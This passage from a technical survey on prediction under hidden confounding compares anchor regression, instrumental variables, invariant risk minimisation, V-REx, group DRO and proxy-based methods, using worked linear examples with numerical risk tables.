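A third theorem bounds the sampling error. With n source cases, n target cases and bounded variables, using sample averages instead of true averages raises the objective by at most order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The bound grows with η and applies to the global minimiser, which the search may not find.

### When the covariates shift for another reason

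All these results assume that only the distribution of H differs, so that any change in the second moments of X marks a confounded direction. Suppose instead that the distribution of H stays the same in the two-covariate example and the second moment of Z rises from 1 to 9. The best coefficients do not change, and ERM has a risk of 3 in both environments. But only X₂'s second moment has changed, so with ℓ = 1, a large η and a small ν, the method drops X₂ and keeps the confounded X₁, which raises the target risk to 13.

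Regression coefficients can stay stable even when the distribution of the covariates changes. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, study regressions whose coefficients change over time. They divide the covariate space into orthogonal subspaces that are uncorrelated at every time, and keep those on which the best coefficients never change. In their two-covariate example, the variances fluctuate in both directions, but the best coefficients change in only one. A penalty on changes in second moments would apply to both directions. Lazzaretto and colleagues can distinguish the two directions because they have outcomes from many times.

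The predictor they keep also does at least as well as the best constant prediction in every period, provided that the division into subspaces continues to hold. ERM does worse than a constant prediction in the example with β = −1.8 and γ = 2, where using X₁ raises the target risk from 4.6 to 11.

The shift may also act on X₁ independently of H, as in the second target compared earlier. The covariates have the same distribution in both targets, so the method returns the same predictor for each. The table shows the risk when X₁ is left out and γ = 2.

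| Direct effect of X₁ | First target: H varies more | Second target: X₁ varies more, independently of H | ERM, either target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | 4.6 | 30.2 | 11 |
| 0 | 37 | 5 | 11 |
| 1 | 83 | 19 | 11 |

In the second target, using only the unaffected covariates does better if β/γ lies between −0.5 and 0.3, a range that starts where the first target's range ends. Leaving out X₁ can now help only if its source slope has the same sign as γ, the reverse of the rule for the first target, because the best slope moves towards the direct effect and away from the confounded one. The analyst therefore has to know why a covariate shifted before deciding whether to drop it.

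If the cause is known to be independent of H, the analyst can do better than dropping the covariate. *Generative Invariance* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2024) also uses unlabelled target covariates, but assumes that the covariance between X and the causal residual Y − βX is the same in both environments. After estimating β and this covariance, K, the analyst can adjust the prediction rule to the target. With one covariate of mean zero, the adjusted slope is β + K/E_T[X²]. In the running example, this is 1 + 2/10 = 1.2, the best slope for the second target. In the first target, where K is larger than in the source, using this slope would give nearly three times ERM's risk.

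## Which assumptions make the failure predictable

Unlabelled target covariates do not reveal why a distribution shifted, so predicting the failure requires assumptions. With enough of them, an analyst can work out ERM's target risk before seeing any target outcomes. The usual assumptions are that the equations are linear, that their coefficients stay the same, that the shift acts only through the confounder or through an added term, that the noise is unrelated to whatever drives the shift, and that the target shifts in directions already seen in training. Data can contradict some of these assumptions but not all. *Causality and Generalizability* stresses that inferring causal effects from observational data always requires some assumptions that no data could refute.

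### Linearity

Because the equations are linear, the risk of a linear predictor depends on the distribution of H only through its second moment.

An analyst can look for curvature in the source residuals, but a curve that is almost invisible there can matter a great deal in the target. Suppose that H has a slightly curved effect on the outcome in the running example:

Y = X + 2H + 0.2H² + ε.

The ERM slope is still 2, and the extra term raises the source risk only from 3 to 3.12. Adding X² to the regression would explain less than 1 per cent of the remaining variance, so a sample of a few hundred cases would probably not reveal the curve. In the target, where the second moment of H is 9, the same term adds 0.04 × E[H⁴] = 9.72 to the risk, raising it from 11 to 20.7.

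### Unchanged coefficients

Constant coefficients connect the environments. If they can change, the source data reveal little about the target, and the change may not be visible in the covariates. For example, if the confounding strength γ doubles from 2 to 4 in the target and nothing else changes, the distribution of X stays the same, but the best slope rises from 2 to 3 and ERM's risk rises from 3 to 11. Reversing the effect of H on X, so that X = −H + W, also raises ERM's risk to 11 without changing the distribution of X.

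Outcomes from at least three environments allow a partial check of these assumptions. If only the second moment of H differs between environments, the change in E[XY] divided by the change in E[X²] is the same for every pair. Ratios that differ by more than sampling error would refute the combined assumptions, but matching ratios do not prove them, because the ratio is also constant when only independent variation in X differs.

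### Shifts that act only through the confounder

If the shift acts only through H, a change in the covariates' second moments is a sign of the shift. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues propose a permutation test for such a change. The analyst computes the second-moment matrix of the covariates in each environment and takes the operator norm of the difference, which is the largest change in any single direction. The analyst then pools all the cases, assigns them at random to two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the norm. After many shuffles, the analyst checks whether the original norm exceeds, say, 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

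A significant result is evidence that the covariates have a new distribution. It does not identify which directions changed, though Dharmakeerthi and colleagues consider this unnecessary for their method. It also does not identify the cause, since the two targets with identical covariates would give the same result. Shuffling is exact only for the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical, so a difference in their tails can also affect the result.

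A non-significant result is reassuring only if the other premises hold. With 100 cases from each environment, the test would usually fail to detect a rise in the second moment of H from 1 to 1.2. That rise would do little harm in the linear model, where ERM's excess risk would be about 0.02. But the test would also fail to detect the doubling of γ, however large the sample.

Finding the cause of a shift requires more information, such as a record of something that drives it.

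### Anchor regression

An anchor A is an observed variable that no variable in the system causes, such as a region, a period or an experimental batch. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use one to protect a linear predictor against shifts like those in the training data. They stack X, Y and H into one vector V and assume that

V = BV + N + FA.

The matrix B holds the effects of the variables on one another, N holds noise terms that are independent of A, and F holds the effects of the anchor. All the variables have mean zero. The anchor may affect any of X, Y and H, and the analyst does not need to know which.

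For any coefficients b, the prediction error Y − bX splits into the part that a linear function of A predicts, written P_A(Y − bX), and the rest. If A is a label for groups of cases, P_A(Y − bX) is the average error in each group. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

E[((Y − bX) − P_A(Y − bX))²] + κE[(P_A(Y − bX))²].

At κ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary risk, so the method is ERM. At κ = 0, it is least squares after adjusting X and Y for the anchor. Values above 1 penalise predictors whose average error differs between groups. The estimate is computed by scaling the anchor-predicted parts of X and Y by √κ, leaving the other parts unchanged, and running least squares on the result. The usual standard errors do not apply to this regression. The estimators belong to a family long known in econometrics as K-class estimators, and *Causality and Generalizability* proves that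 K-class estimators in general have robustness guarantees of this kind.

The guarantee is an equality. For every b, the objective equals the largest risk over environments in which a shift v replaces FA, where

vvᵀ ≼ κF E[AAᵀ]Fᵀ.

The symbol ≼ means that, in every direction, the squared shift is at most κ times the average squared shift in training. A version for random shifts puts the same limit on the average of vvᵀ.

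Solving the model for V shows that the prediction error is uᵀ(N + FA), where the vector u depends only on b and B. The risk in a shifted environment is therefore E[(uᵀN)²] + (uᵀv)². The first term is the same in every environment. The largest permitted value of the second is κuᵀF E[AAᵀ]Fᵀu, which is κ times the mean square of the part of the training error that the anchor predicts.

The equality holds for every b, including the ERM coefficients, so ERM's worst-case risk is a straight line in κ that the analyst can estimate from training residuals. With a group label as the anchor, the slope is the average squared group mean of the residuals, and the intercept is their average within-group variance.

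In the running example, let the confounder be H = A + H₀, where A and H₀ are independent and each has variance 0.5. The ERM error is then

H − W + ε = A + (H₀ − W + ε).

The part that the anchor predicts has variance 0.5, and the rest has variance 2.5. ERM's worst-case risk is therefore 2.5 + 0.5κ, which is 3 at κ = 1 and 11 at κ = 17. At κ = 17, the second moment of H is 0.5 + 17 × 0.5 = 9, as in the target.

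| Shift strength κ | Largest second moment of H | Anchor regression slope | Its worst-case risk | ERM's worst-case risk | Source risk of the anchor regression slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 17 | 9 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 11 | 4.28 |
| No limit | No limit | 3 | 5 | No limit | 5 |

The source data determine the line but not which value of κ to use. Rothenhäusler and colleagues offer one guide for normal variables and a single anchor. Setting κ to 3.84, the 95th percentile of a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, minimises the 95th percentile of the average squared error across anchor values. On the same scale, κ = 17 corresponds to an anchor value so extreme that only about one training case in 27,000 would exceed it, so nothing in the source data would suggest preparing for a shift of that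 size.

Extrapolating the line far from κ = 1 also magnifies sampling error. With 20 cases per group, chance differences between the group averages add about 2.5/20 = 0.125 to the estimated slope unless the analyst corrects for them. At κ = 17, this makes the predicted risk about 2 too high.

If the shift is additive, meaning that the anchor only adds a term to the equations, it moves the averages of X and Y but leaves their variances and covariance the same in every group, which can be checked in the data. This assumption fails when groups differ in how much H varies but not in its average. The average error is then zero in every group, so the estimated line is flat, and anchor regression gives the same slope as ERM at every κ.

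### Instrumental variables and very large shifts

As κ grows, only the error that the anchor predicts matters. With one anchor and one covariate, the slope approaches

Cov(A, Y) / Cov(A, X).

This ratio is the instrumental-variable estimator. It equals the direct effect β because a valid instrument affects Y only through X, so each unit change it causes in X changes Y by β. With several instruments, two-stage least squares generalises the ratio by first predicting X from the instruments and then regressing Y on the prediction.

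In the table, A is not a valid instrument, because it acts through H. A unit of A raises X by 1 and Y by 3, so the limit is 3, the constant-risk coefficient. Now suppose A contributes to the covariate noise instead: W = A + W₀, where each part has variance 0.5 and H no longer depends on A. The joint distribution of X and Y in the source is the same as before, so the ERM slope is still 2. ERM's worst-case risk is still 2.5 + 0.5κ. But A is now a valid instrument, and a unit of A raises both X and Y by 1, so the limit is 1. At κ = 17, the anchor regression slope is 1.2 instead of 2.8.

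These are the best slopes for the two targets that the analyst could not distinguish using unlabelled covariates. If the anchor is recorded, the analyst gets the appropriate correction in either case without knowing the causal graph. But the analyst must now also assume that the target shifts for the same reason that the anchor's groups differ in training.

Anchor regression therefore requires weaker assumptions than causal estimation. Critics of Tabellini's study argue that nineteenth-century literacy affected regional output by some route other than culture. If they are right, researchers cannot use literacy to estimate the effect of culture, but it might still serve as an anchor. An anchor must be exogenous, however, and early urbanisation may well have influenced literacy.

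The model of Dharmakeerthi and colleagues requires that the confounder not affect the covariates in every direction. An observed instrument would also relax this requirement.

With a single anchor and a single covariate, the data cannot show that the instrument is invalid, because any ratio is compatible with a valid one. A test is possible when there are more anchors than covariates. Rothenhäusler and colleagues' projectability condition holds exactly when some b leaves an error that the anchors cannot predict. In the running example, the condition fails if one anchor acts through H and another through W, because the slope would have to be both 3 and 1. Every slope's worst-case risk then grows without limit. If there are no more anchors than covariates and the anchors' effects on the covariates are linearly independent, the condition always holds, so passing the test is no evidence for the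 model.

Comparing the slopes at κ = 0 and κ → ∞ is another check that needs no target data. If the two are equal, anchor regression gives the same slope at every κ. If the projectability condition also holds, this slope has the same risk under any shift that the anchor could cause. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this anchor stability. In the running example, the slopes are 1.67 and 3 when the anchor acts through H, and this difference is a warning sign. Without confounding, both slopes would be 1.

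### Exogenous noise

The prediction line is valid only if the anchor is unrelated to the noise. Suppose H = A + H₀ and, in the source, W = A + W₀, with every component again having variance 0.5. The ERM slope is still 2, but the prediction error is H₀ − W₀ + ε, which does not contain A, so the estimated worst-case risk is 2 at every κ.

This is correct if A causes the changes in both H and W, because a larger A then moves them together and the errors cancel. But A and W may be correlated only because they share an outside cause. A could then vary more in the target without any change in W. If the second moment of H rises to 9, while W has variance 1 and is no longer correlated with H, ERM's risk is 11 instead of the predicted 2. The source data are identical in the two cases, so no test on them can distinguish the cases.

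The slopes at κ = 0 and κ → ∞ also both equal 2 in this example, despite the confounding. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor stability implies no confounding only under a further assumption that rules out exact cancellations like this one.

The choice of anchor can break exogeneity. Grouping towns into regions by their current prosperity, for instance, would make the outcome a cause of the label. Using an old border is safer, though whatever determined the border might also have influenced the towns.

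### Noisy anchors

Often the analyst has only an imperfect measure of what drives the shift. In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) study what happens when anchor regression uses a noisy proxy for such a variable. Their example is socioeconomic status, which affects both current health and later outcomes but may be missing from medical records.

Let A₁ = A + noise be the proxy, and let ρ be its reliability ratio, the share of its variance that comes from A. With one anchor, using the proxy at strength κ protects only against shifts up to 1 + ρ(κ − 1) times those in training. If the noise has variance 0.5, the same as A in the running example, then ρ is 0.5, and an analyst who sets κ = 17 is protected only against shifts up to 9 times those in training.

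Choosing too small a correction raises the target risk only modestly here, from 4.6 to 4.78, because the slope is 2.67 instead of 2.8. The forecast of ERM's failure is further off. The proxy predicts only half as much of the squared residual error as A would, so the estimated risk at κ = 17 is 3 + 16 × 0.25 = 7, when the true risk is 11.

An analyst who knew ρ could compensate by using κ = 33, but X, Y and one proxy do not generally determine ρ. With several anchors, there may be no single κ that gives the intended protection, even if the noise is known, because the noise can shrink some directions more than others. Under mild conditions, the noise does not affect the limit κ → ∞, because a predictor whose error is unrelated to A also has an error unrelated to the proxy.

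Two proxies with independent noise solve the problem. Oberst and colleagues replace the penalty with

E[(Y − bX)A₁] · E[(Y − bX)A₂] / E[A₁A₂],

written here for a single anchor. Noise in one proxy is unrelated to the other proxy and to the prediction error, so it averages out of all three factors. For the ERM slope, the result is 0.5 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.5, which restores the original line. Each proxy must respond to every component of the anchor. If one recorded only income and the other only education, neither would reveal the noise in the other. The independence of the noise is a further assumption, and two survey questions answered by the same people in the same mood could easily violate it.

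### Shifts in unseen directions

Anchor regression allows for shifts larger than those seen in training, but only in the same directions. Kostin and colleagues study what is possible when the target environment also shifts in directions not seen in training. They assume that the shifts act only on the covariates, not on H or Y.

Training environments of this kind determine only β_seen, the part of the direct effect β along the directions in which the covariates shifted. Many values of the remaining part fit the training data equally well, each with a different amount of confounding. If the target shifts only in seen directions, the worst-case risk of every predictor can still be computed. If it shifts in new directions, the data are compatible with a set of possible risks.

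Kostin and colleagues therefore take the worst case over both the shift and the unknown part of β. They assume that β has at most some known length, which limits the unknown part to a length m. Let κ limit the shifts in seen directions and κ′ those in unseen ones. The worst-case risk is

R_ref(b) + κ(β_seen − b)ᵀQ(β_seen − b) + κ′(m + ‖Uᵀb‖)².

R_ref is the risk in an unshifted training environment, Q is the second-moment matrix of the training shifts, and the columns of U span the unseen directions that may shift. The last term arises because a shift in an unseen direction multiplies the difference between the true and fitted coefficients in that direction. The fitted coefficient b has length ‖Uᵀb‖ in the unseen directions, where the true coefficient may have length m and point the opposite way.

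Consider an example with two covariates:

X₁ = A + H + W₁

X₂ = H + W₂

Y = X₁ + X₂ + 2H + ε.

All the variables on the right other than the covariates have second moment 1 in the pooled training data. The anchor moves only X₁, so the data determine that β₁ is 1 but do not determine β₂. Suppose the analyst can assume only that β₂ lies between −1 and 1, so m = 1.

| Predictor | Weights on X₁ and X₂ | Worst-case rise in risk per unit of κ′ | Actual rise per unit of κ′, as β₂ = 1 | Rise per unit of the second moment of H |
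|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.40, 1.80 | 7.84 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Anchor regression, κ = 5 | 1.15, 1.92 | 8.54 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| X₁ only | 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

ERM and anchor regression do about equally badly in the worst case because the anchor penalty applies only to variation that A causes. The penalty lowers the weight on X₁ and, if anything, shifts reliance to X₂. Kostin and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk of both methods grows in proportion to κ′, and that it grows faster than necessary when the confounding extends to the unseen directions.

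The smallest possible rate is m², and only a predictor that gives the unseen directions no weight achieves it. For small κ′, the benefit of using X₂ outweighs its risk, and the best predictor is close to anchor regression. Once κ′ is large enough, the best predictor ignores X₂. In the example, with κ = 1, this happens at κ′ = 3.

Ignoring X₂ is the right choice if β₂ = −1, but the true value in the example is 1, where ignoring X₂ does worse than either alternative. An analyst with good reason to believe β₂ is positive should use that knowledge instead of a symmetrical limit.

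The last column of the table covers the shift that Kostin and colleagues exclude, in which H itself varies more. Y then changes directly as well as through the covariates, and dropping X₂ makes the error far more sensitive to H. Their advice to ignore unseen directions therefore does not apply to a confounder shift. An analyst who expects such a shift would need bounds on how much Y changes in total when H changes, not only on β.

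### Using the means of the covariates

Generative Invariance, the method that adjusts the slope to unlabelled target covariates, needs separate values for the direct effect and the confounding. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, explain how it can obtain them from one source environment with one covariate. They fit

Y = βX + k(X − μ) + noise,

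where μ is the mean of X, and k is the covariance between X and the causal residual divided by the variance of X. This is a line with slope β + k and intercept −kμ. If μ is not zero, the two fitted numbers determine β and k. If μ is zero, only their sum matters and the data cannot separate them.

The method's estimate of β reduces to the mean of Y divided by the mean of X, so it assumes that the causal residual has mean zero. If X has mean 2 in the running example for a reason unrelated to H, Y also has mean 2, and the method correctly returns β = 1. If Y had an additional baseline of 4, its mean would be 6 and the method would return 3. Centring the variables first, as anchor regression requires, would make both means zero and leave the ratio undefined.

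A non-zero mean of H also violates the assumption. If H has mean 2, then X has mean 2, Y has mean 6 and the ratio is 3, the constant-risk coefficient. Adjusting the slope to a target variance of 10 gives 3 − 2/10 = 2.8, the best slope when H varies more. When the mean of X comes from a source unrelated to H, the same steps give 1.2, the best slope for the other target. In this linear example, the method works whenever the variable that gives X its mean is also the one whose distribution shifts, even though its estimate of the causal effect may be wrong.

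With several covariates, identification requires the mean vectors of the environments to span the whole covariate space, so there must be at least as many environments as covariates. An analyst can check from the data whether the means span the space. A near failure is more troublesome than an exact one because the original estimator still returns an answer, but an unstable one. García Meixide and Ríos Insua address this with a Bayesian version, whose estimates move towards the prior distribution instead of becoming erratic as the means approach linear dependence. This keeps the predictions stable, but an apparently precise estimate of β may then reflect the prior more than the data.

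### A guarantee without a causal model

Berarducci and colleagues drop nearly all assumptions about how the data arise. Their version of causal regularisation requires two labelled training environments with finite second moments. The equations that generate the data may be nonlinear and may differ between the environments, and only the predictor has to be linear.

The method collects the second moments of X and Y, including E[XY], into one matrix per environment. It protects against every environment whose matrix is at most the average of the two training matrices plus s/2 times a matrix measuring the difference between them. For any predictor, the worst-case risk over this set is the average training risk plus s/2 times a penalty. With one covariate, the penalty is the absolute change in E[X²] between the training environments times the squared distance between the predictor's coefficient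 and the coefficient at which the risk has the same slope in both.

If training outcomes come from both the running example's source and the environment where H has second moment 9, pooled ERM (s = 0) fits a slope of 2.67. The slope rises to 2.8 at s = 1 and approaches 3 as s grows. Anchor regression with an environment label would stay at 2.67 for every κ, because both environments have mean zero and the label predicts no part of the error. Berarducci and colleagues point out that even when the means differ, a label for two environments imposes only one restriction, which is not enough to determine the coefficients of two covariates.

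The guarantee follows from algebra, but it applies only if the next environment belongs to the protected set. Target covariates alone aren't enough to check this, because membership also depends on E[XY] and E[Y²]. The target where X varies more independently of H has the same covariates as the second training environment, but its joint second moments fall outside the protected set for every value of s.

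Cross-validation does not help with this choice either. Berarducci and colleagues select s by how stable the predictor's risk is between the two training environments in held-out data. A large selected value indicates that the difference between those environments can be estimated well from the data, but it does not indicate how far the next environment will lie from them.

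## Training on several environments and adding proxies

An analyst who has outcomes from several environments can pool all the cases and run least squares as before. Pooling changes the coefficient, but the coefficient still depends on the confounder.

### Pooled least squares

Suppose a share π_e of the training cases comes from environment e. The pooled averages of XXᵀ and XY are weighted averages of the separate environments' values, and both depend linearly on Λ_e. Pooled ERM therefore gives the same coefficient as a single environment with the average second moment

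Λ̄ = Σ_e π_eΛ_e.

Dharmakeerthi and colleagues' formula for one environment still holds, with Λ̄ in place of Λ_e. With one covariate, the pooled slope is β + γλ̄/(λ̄ + τ²).

In the running example, the slope depends on how many cases someone happened to collect in each environment. If half the cases come from the source, with λ = 1, and half from the environment with λ = 9, then λ̄ is 5 and the slope is 2.67. With nine source cases for every case from the other environment, the slope is 2.29.

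Pooling lowers the risk in some new environments and raises it in others. If λ = 25 in the new environment, the pooled slope of 2.67 has a risk of 6.56, compared with 27 for the slope trained on the source alone and 4.85 for the best possible slope. If the confounder is absent (λ = 0), pooling raises the risk from 2 to 3.78.

Pooling data from several environments also fails to recover the direct effect unless the environments' biases happen to cancel, as in the earlier result by Ahuja and colleagues. In their proof, the bias comes from a vector ρ_e for each environment, the average product of the covariates and the outcome noise, which includes the hidden confounder's contribution. The biases cancel only if Σ_e π_eρ_e is zero, where π_e is the proportion of the data from environment e. If at least one ρ_e is non-zero, proportions drawn at random have zero probability of making this sum zero.

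Their theorem also assumes that some recoverable part of the covariates is independent of the noise, which is not true in the running example. But the condition for cancelling does not need that assumption, and it gives a stronger result here. With one covariate, ρ_e = γλ_e has the same sign in every environment, so no proportions can make the biases cancel. They could cancel if, for instance, the confounder raised X in one environment and lowered it in another.

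### A reversed slope that predicts better

A biased slope can still be the better predictor. Suppose β = 1, γ = −2, τ² = 1 and the outcome noise has variance 1. Suppose also that there are three equally large environments, where H has means of −3, 0 and 3 and a variance of 0.25 within each.

The slope within each environment is 0.6, as in the earlier example with these coefficients. In the pooled data, the variance of H is 0.25 + 6 = 6.25, so the slope is 1 − 2 × 6.25/7.25, or about −0.72. This reversal is Simpson's paradox.

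The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within environments, 0.6, and the slope of the line through the three pairs of environment means, −1. The weights are the variances of X within environments (1.25) and between them (6). The slope between environments is −1 because each unit increase in the mean of H raises the mean of X by 1 and lowers the mean of Y by 1.

If the mean of H is 6 in a new environment, the mean of X is also 6 and the mean of Y is 6 − 2 × 6 = −6.

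| Predictor | Average prediction | Average error | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled line, slope −0.72 | −4.3 | −1.7 | 6.7 |
| Within-environment slope 0.6, zero intercept | 3.6 | −9.6 | 94 |
| Direct effect, slope 1 | 6 | −12 | 146 |
| Constant-risk slope, −1 | −6 | 0 | 5 |
| Within-environment slope plus the environment's mean of X | −6 | 0 | 1.8 |

The pooled slope has the wrong sign as an estimate of the effect of X, yet predicting with it gives less than a twentieth of the risk of predicting with the direct effect. A high X in the new environment mostly indicates a high H, which lowers Y, and the pooled slope reflects this pattern because it is fitted to differences between environments. The within-environment slope is correct for comparing two cases from the same environment, but predicting Y in the new environment also requires an intercept for that environment, and using zero is incorrect.

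### Environment means as inputs

The last row of the table supplies the missing intercept. Within an environment where H has mean μ_e, the best line is

Y = 0.6X − 1.6μ_e.

X has the same mean as H here, so the analyst can replace μ_e with the environment's average X and run one pooled regression on X and that average. The coefficients are 0.6 and −1.6. To use the model in a new environment, the analyst needs enough cases there to estimate the average X, but not their outcomes.

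In their simulation, Reddy and colleagues gave a linear regression the mean, standard deviation and quantiles of X in each environment. The regression then recovered the upward trend that the pooled model had reversed, although its accuracy remained limited.

The correction relies on H causing the shift in the mean of X. Suppose X has mean 6 in the new environment for an unrelated reason and H has mean 0, so Y has mean 6. The regression with environment means still predicts −6 on average, an average error of 12, while the within-environment slope with a zero intercept has an average error of only 2.4.

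Means are also uninformative in the running example, where only the spread of H differs. The useful statistic there is the second moment of X, because the best slope can be written as

b_e = 3 − 2/E_e[X²].

The analyst has to include X/E_e[X²] as an input, because adding E_e[X²] separately would move the regression line up or down without changing its slope. Fitting this regression to the source and the environment with λ = 9 gives weights of 3 and −2. The fitted regression then gives the best slope in any new environment where only the second moment of H has changed.

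If the training environments differ in the independent variation in X instead, the same regression learns a slope of 1 + 2/E_e[X²]. At a second moment of 10, this slope is 1.2, whereas the other rule gives 2.8. The analyst can therefore use outcomes from two training environments to tell which explanation fits them, but still has to assume that the next environment differs for the same reason.

### Equal risks and invariant predictors

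Other methods use the environment labels to choose a single predictor for all environments. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) minimises the sum of the training risks plus a penalty proportional to their variance across environments. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest training risk. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) minimises the total training risk using only representations of the inputs for which one prediction rule is optimal in every training environment.

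The table shows the linear predictor each method selects with unlimited data, split equally between the environments with λ = 1 and λ = 9.

| Method | Slope | Risk at λ = 1 | Risk at λ = 9 | Risk in a new environment, λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 2.67 | 3.89 | 4.78 | 6.56 |
| Group DRO | 2.80 | 4.28 | 4.60 | 5.24 |
| V-REx, very large penalty | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| IRM | 0 | 11 | 83 | 227 |

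As the penalty weight grows, the V-REx slope approaches 3, the constant-risk coefficient, but slowly, because the penalty shrinks with the fourth power of the distance from 3. The slope is 2.72 at a weight of 1 and 2.90 at a weight of 100.

If the training environments differ instead in the independent variation in X, the slope that equalises their risks is again the direct effect. If the analyst trains on the source and one environment of each kind, with equal numbers of observations from each, no slope equalises the three risks. V-REx then returns a slope of 2, the same as pooled ERM, whatever the penalty.

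IRM fails for a different reason. With a single covariate, a linear representation is a multiple of X, and a rule built on it is optimal in environment e only if its slope equals b_e, the best slope there. The best slope, 1 + 2λ/(λ + 1), increases with λ, so no slope can be optimal for two different values of λ. The only exception is a representation that multiplies X by zero. Every rule built on it predicts zero everywhere and is trivially optimal, so IRM selects it. IRM also selects this representation when the environments differ in the independent variation in X, because the best slope changes there too.

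Ahuja and colleagues rule out this solution by assuming that all candidate predictors have coefficients above some minimum size. Under this assumption, no candidate in the running example would satisfy the constraint. They show that IRM approaches the predictor they want as the sample grows, provided that part of the covariates is independent of the outcome noise and there are at least 2n training environments for n covariates.

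That predictor may still perform poorly after a confounder shift. In the earlier two-covariate example, IRM selects the predictor that uses only institutions, whose risks are 11 and 83, compared with 3.89 and 4.78 for pooled ERM. Ahuja and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor minimises the worst-case risk, but they assume that the variance of the outcome around it is the same in every environment, which is false here.

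In practice, IRM may end up close to ERM instead of at zero. The usual version replaces the constraint with a penalty, which for one covariate is the average over training environments of

[2b(b − b_e)E_e[X²]]².

This is zero at b = 0, but it also has a local minimum at 2.76, near the best slope for the environment where X varies more. A gradient search that starts from the pooled slope of 2.67 would stop between 2.67 and 2.76 and never reach zero. In the Simpson example, the corresponding minimum and the Group DRO slope are both about −0.8, and V-REx approaches −1. These results fit the report by Reddy and colleagues that all three methods behaved much like the pooled model in their simulation.

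IRM's error rate on the digits with confounded colours was about 45 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for ERM. Ahuja and colleagues describe IRM's result as only marginally better than guessing.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each environment instead of a single invariant relationship. They support this with a theorem about mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. According to the theorem, if a hidden confounder shifts, the information a prediction carries about the outcome equals the information the model's features carry about it within environments, minus the part the prediction does not use.

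The trust example contradicts the theorem. If half the regions come from the source and half from the target, trust carries about 0.095 bits of information about prosperity overall but only 0.069 bits on average within an environment. Using trust itself as the prediction leaves none of its information unused, so the theorem would require the two numbers to be equal. The proof bounds the same quantity from above and below with two inequalities that can both hold only when they are equalities. The advice is still reasonable, since the regression with environment means did best in the Simpson example, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

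### Proxies for the confounder

A proxy is an observed variable that carries information about the confounder. Let us add

V = H + N

to the running example, where N has mean zero, variance 0.1 and is independent of everything else. In the regional data, V could be an old estimate of the urban population.

X and V are now two noisy measurements of H. The best linear guess weights each by the inverse of its noise variance, which is 1 for X and 10 for V, and allows for the spread of H itself:

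Ĥ = (X + 10V)/(1/λ + 1 + 10).

In the source, where λ = 1, the denominator is 12. The prediction is X + 2Ĥ, so ERM gives X a weight of 1.17 and V a weight of 1.67. Substituting for X and V, the prediction error is

2(H − Ĥ) + ε = (H − W − 10N)/6 + ε.

Its risk is therefore (λ + 1 + 100 × 0.1)/36 + 1, which is 1.33 in the source and 1.56 in the target, where λ = 9. Without the proxy, the same shift raised ERM's risk from 3 to 11.

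| Noise variance of the proxy | Weight on X | Source risk | Target risk | Best possible target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proxy | 2 | 3 | 11 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 5.89 | 2.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a noise variance of 0.1, the model's risk rises by only 1/36 for each unit of λ, instead of by 1. The weight on X also approaches the direct effect, because the model no longer has to use X as a stand-in for the confounder.

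Several weak proxies can replace a strong one. Twenty proxies with independent noise of variance 2 are together as informative as one with noise of variance 0.1. Reddy and colleagues similarly found in simulations that the squared error fell both as they added proxies (up to 20, each equal to a tenth of the confounder plus noise) and as they made a single proxy less noisy.

They argue more generally that such covariates reduce concept shift, though one step of their proof relies on a relation that they say "usually" holds. Whether the claim holds can depend on how one measures the shift. Suppose the noise in X has variance 100, so X reveals almost nothing about H, and the analyst adds a mediocre proxy with noise variance 3. The target risk falls from 36.3 to 21.7, but the excess risk rises from 2.3 to 11.9 because the model now relies on an estimate of H that depends on λ.

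A proxy also has to measure the confounder in the same way in every environment. If V is 3 units too high in the target, perhaps because officials there counted smaller settlements as towns, every prediction is 5 units too high. The risk is then 26.6, more than twice what it would be without the proxy.

### One expert for each value of the confounder

Sometimes a proxy is available in the training data but not where the model will be used. Prashant and colleagues developed a method for this situation. It assumes that the confounder takes a limited number of values and that the proxy is discrete or has been divided into categories.

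During training, a neural network called the encoder estimates P_S(h | x), the probability of each confounder value given the inputs. A matrix called the decoder holds P(v | h), the probability of each proxy value given the confounder. The proxy is assumed to be unrelated to the inputs once the confounder is known, so the two parts together should predict it:

P_S(v | x) = Σ_h P(v | h) · P_S(h | x).

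The method fits both parts to the observed inputs and proxies. It then trains a mixture of experts, a model with a separate predictor of Y for each value of the confounder. The encoder's probabilities set each expert's weight in a prediction. Because the experts share all layers except the last, they overfit less when some confounder values are rare.

In a new environment, the experts stay the same and only their weights change. The method compares the encoder's average output on source and target inputs to estimate how much more or less common each confounder value has become. It then multiplies the encoder's probabilities by these ratios and rescales them to add up to one. The same calculation corrected the trust example, but there the confounder was recorded and here it is inferred.

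Inferring the confounder is the difficult step because many encoder and decoder pairs can fit the same data. Prashant and colleagues prove that the encoder is approximately correct under two further conditions. First, the rows of the decoder must be linearly independent, so the proxy needs at least as many values as the confounder. Second, each confounder value must have probability at least η given some input, where η is above one half. The error is at most of order (1 − η)/(2η − 1), which approaches zero as η approaches 1 and grows without limit as η approaches one half.

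The trust example narrowly fails the second condition, because a high-trust region in the source had large towns with probability 0.5. Suppose an old map marks a town in 90 per cent of regions with large towns and 10 per cent of regions without them. The map then shows a town in 50 per cent of high-trust regions and 18 per cent of low-trust ones.

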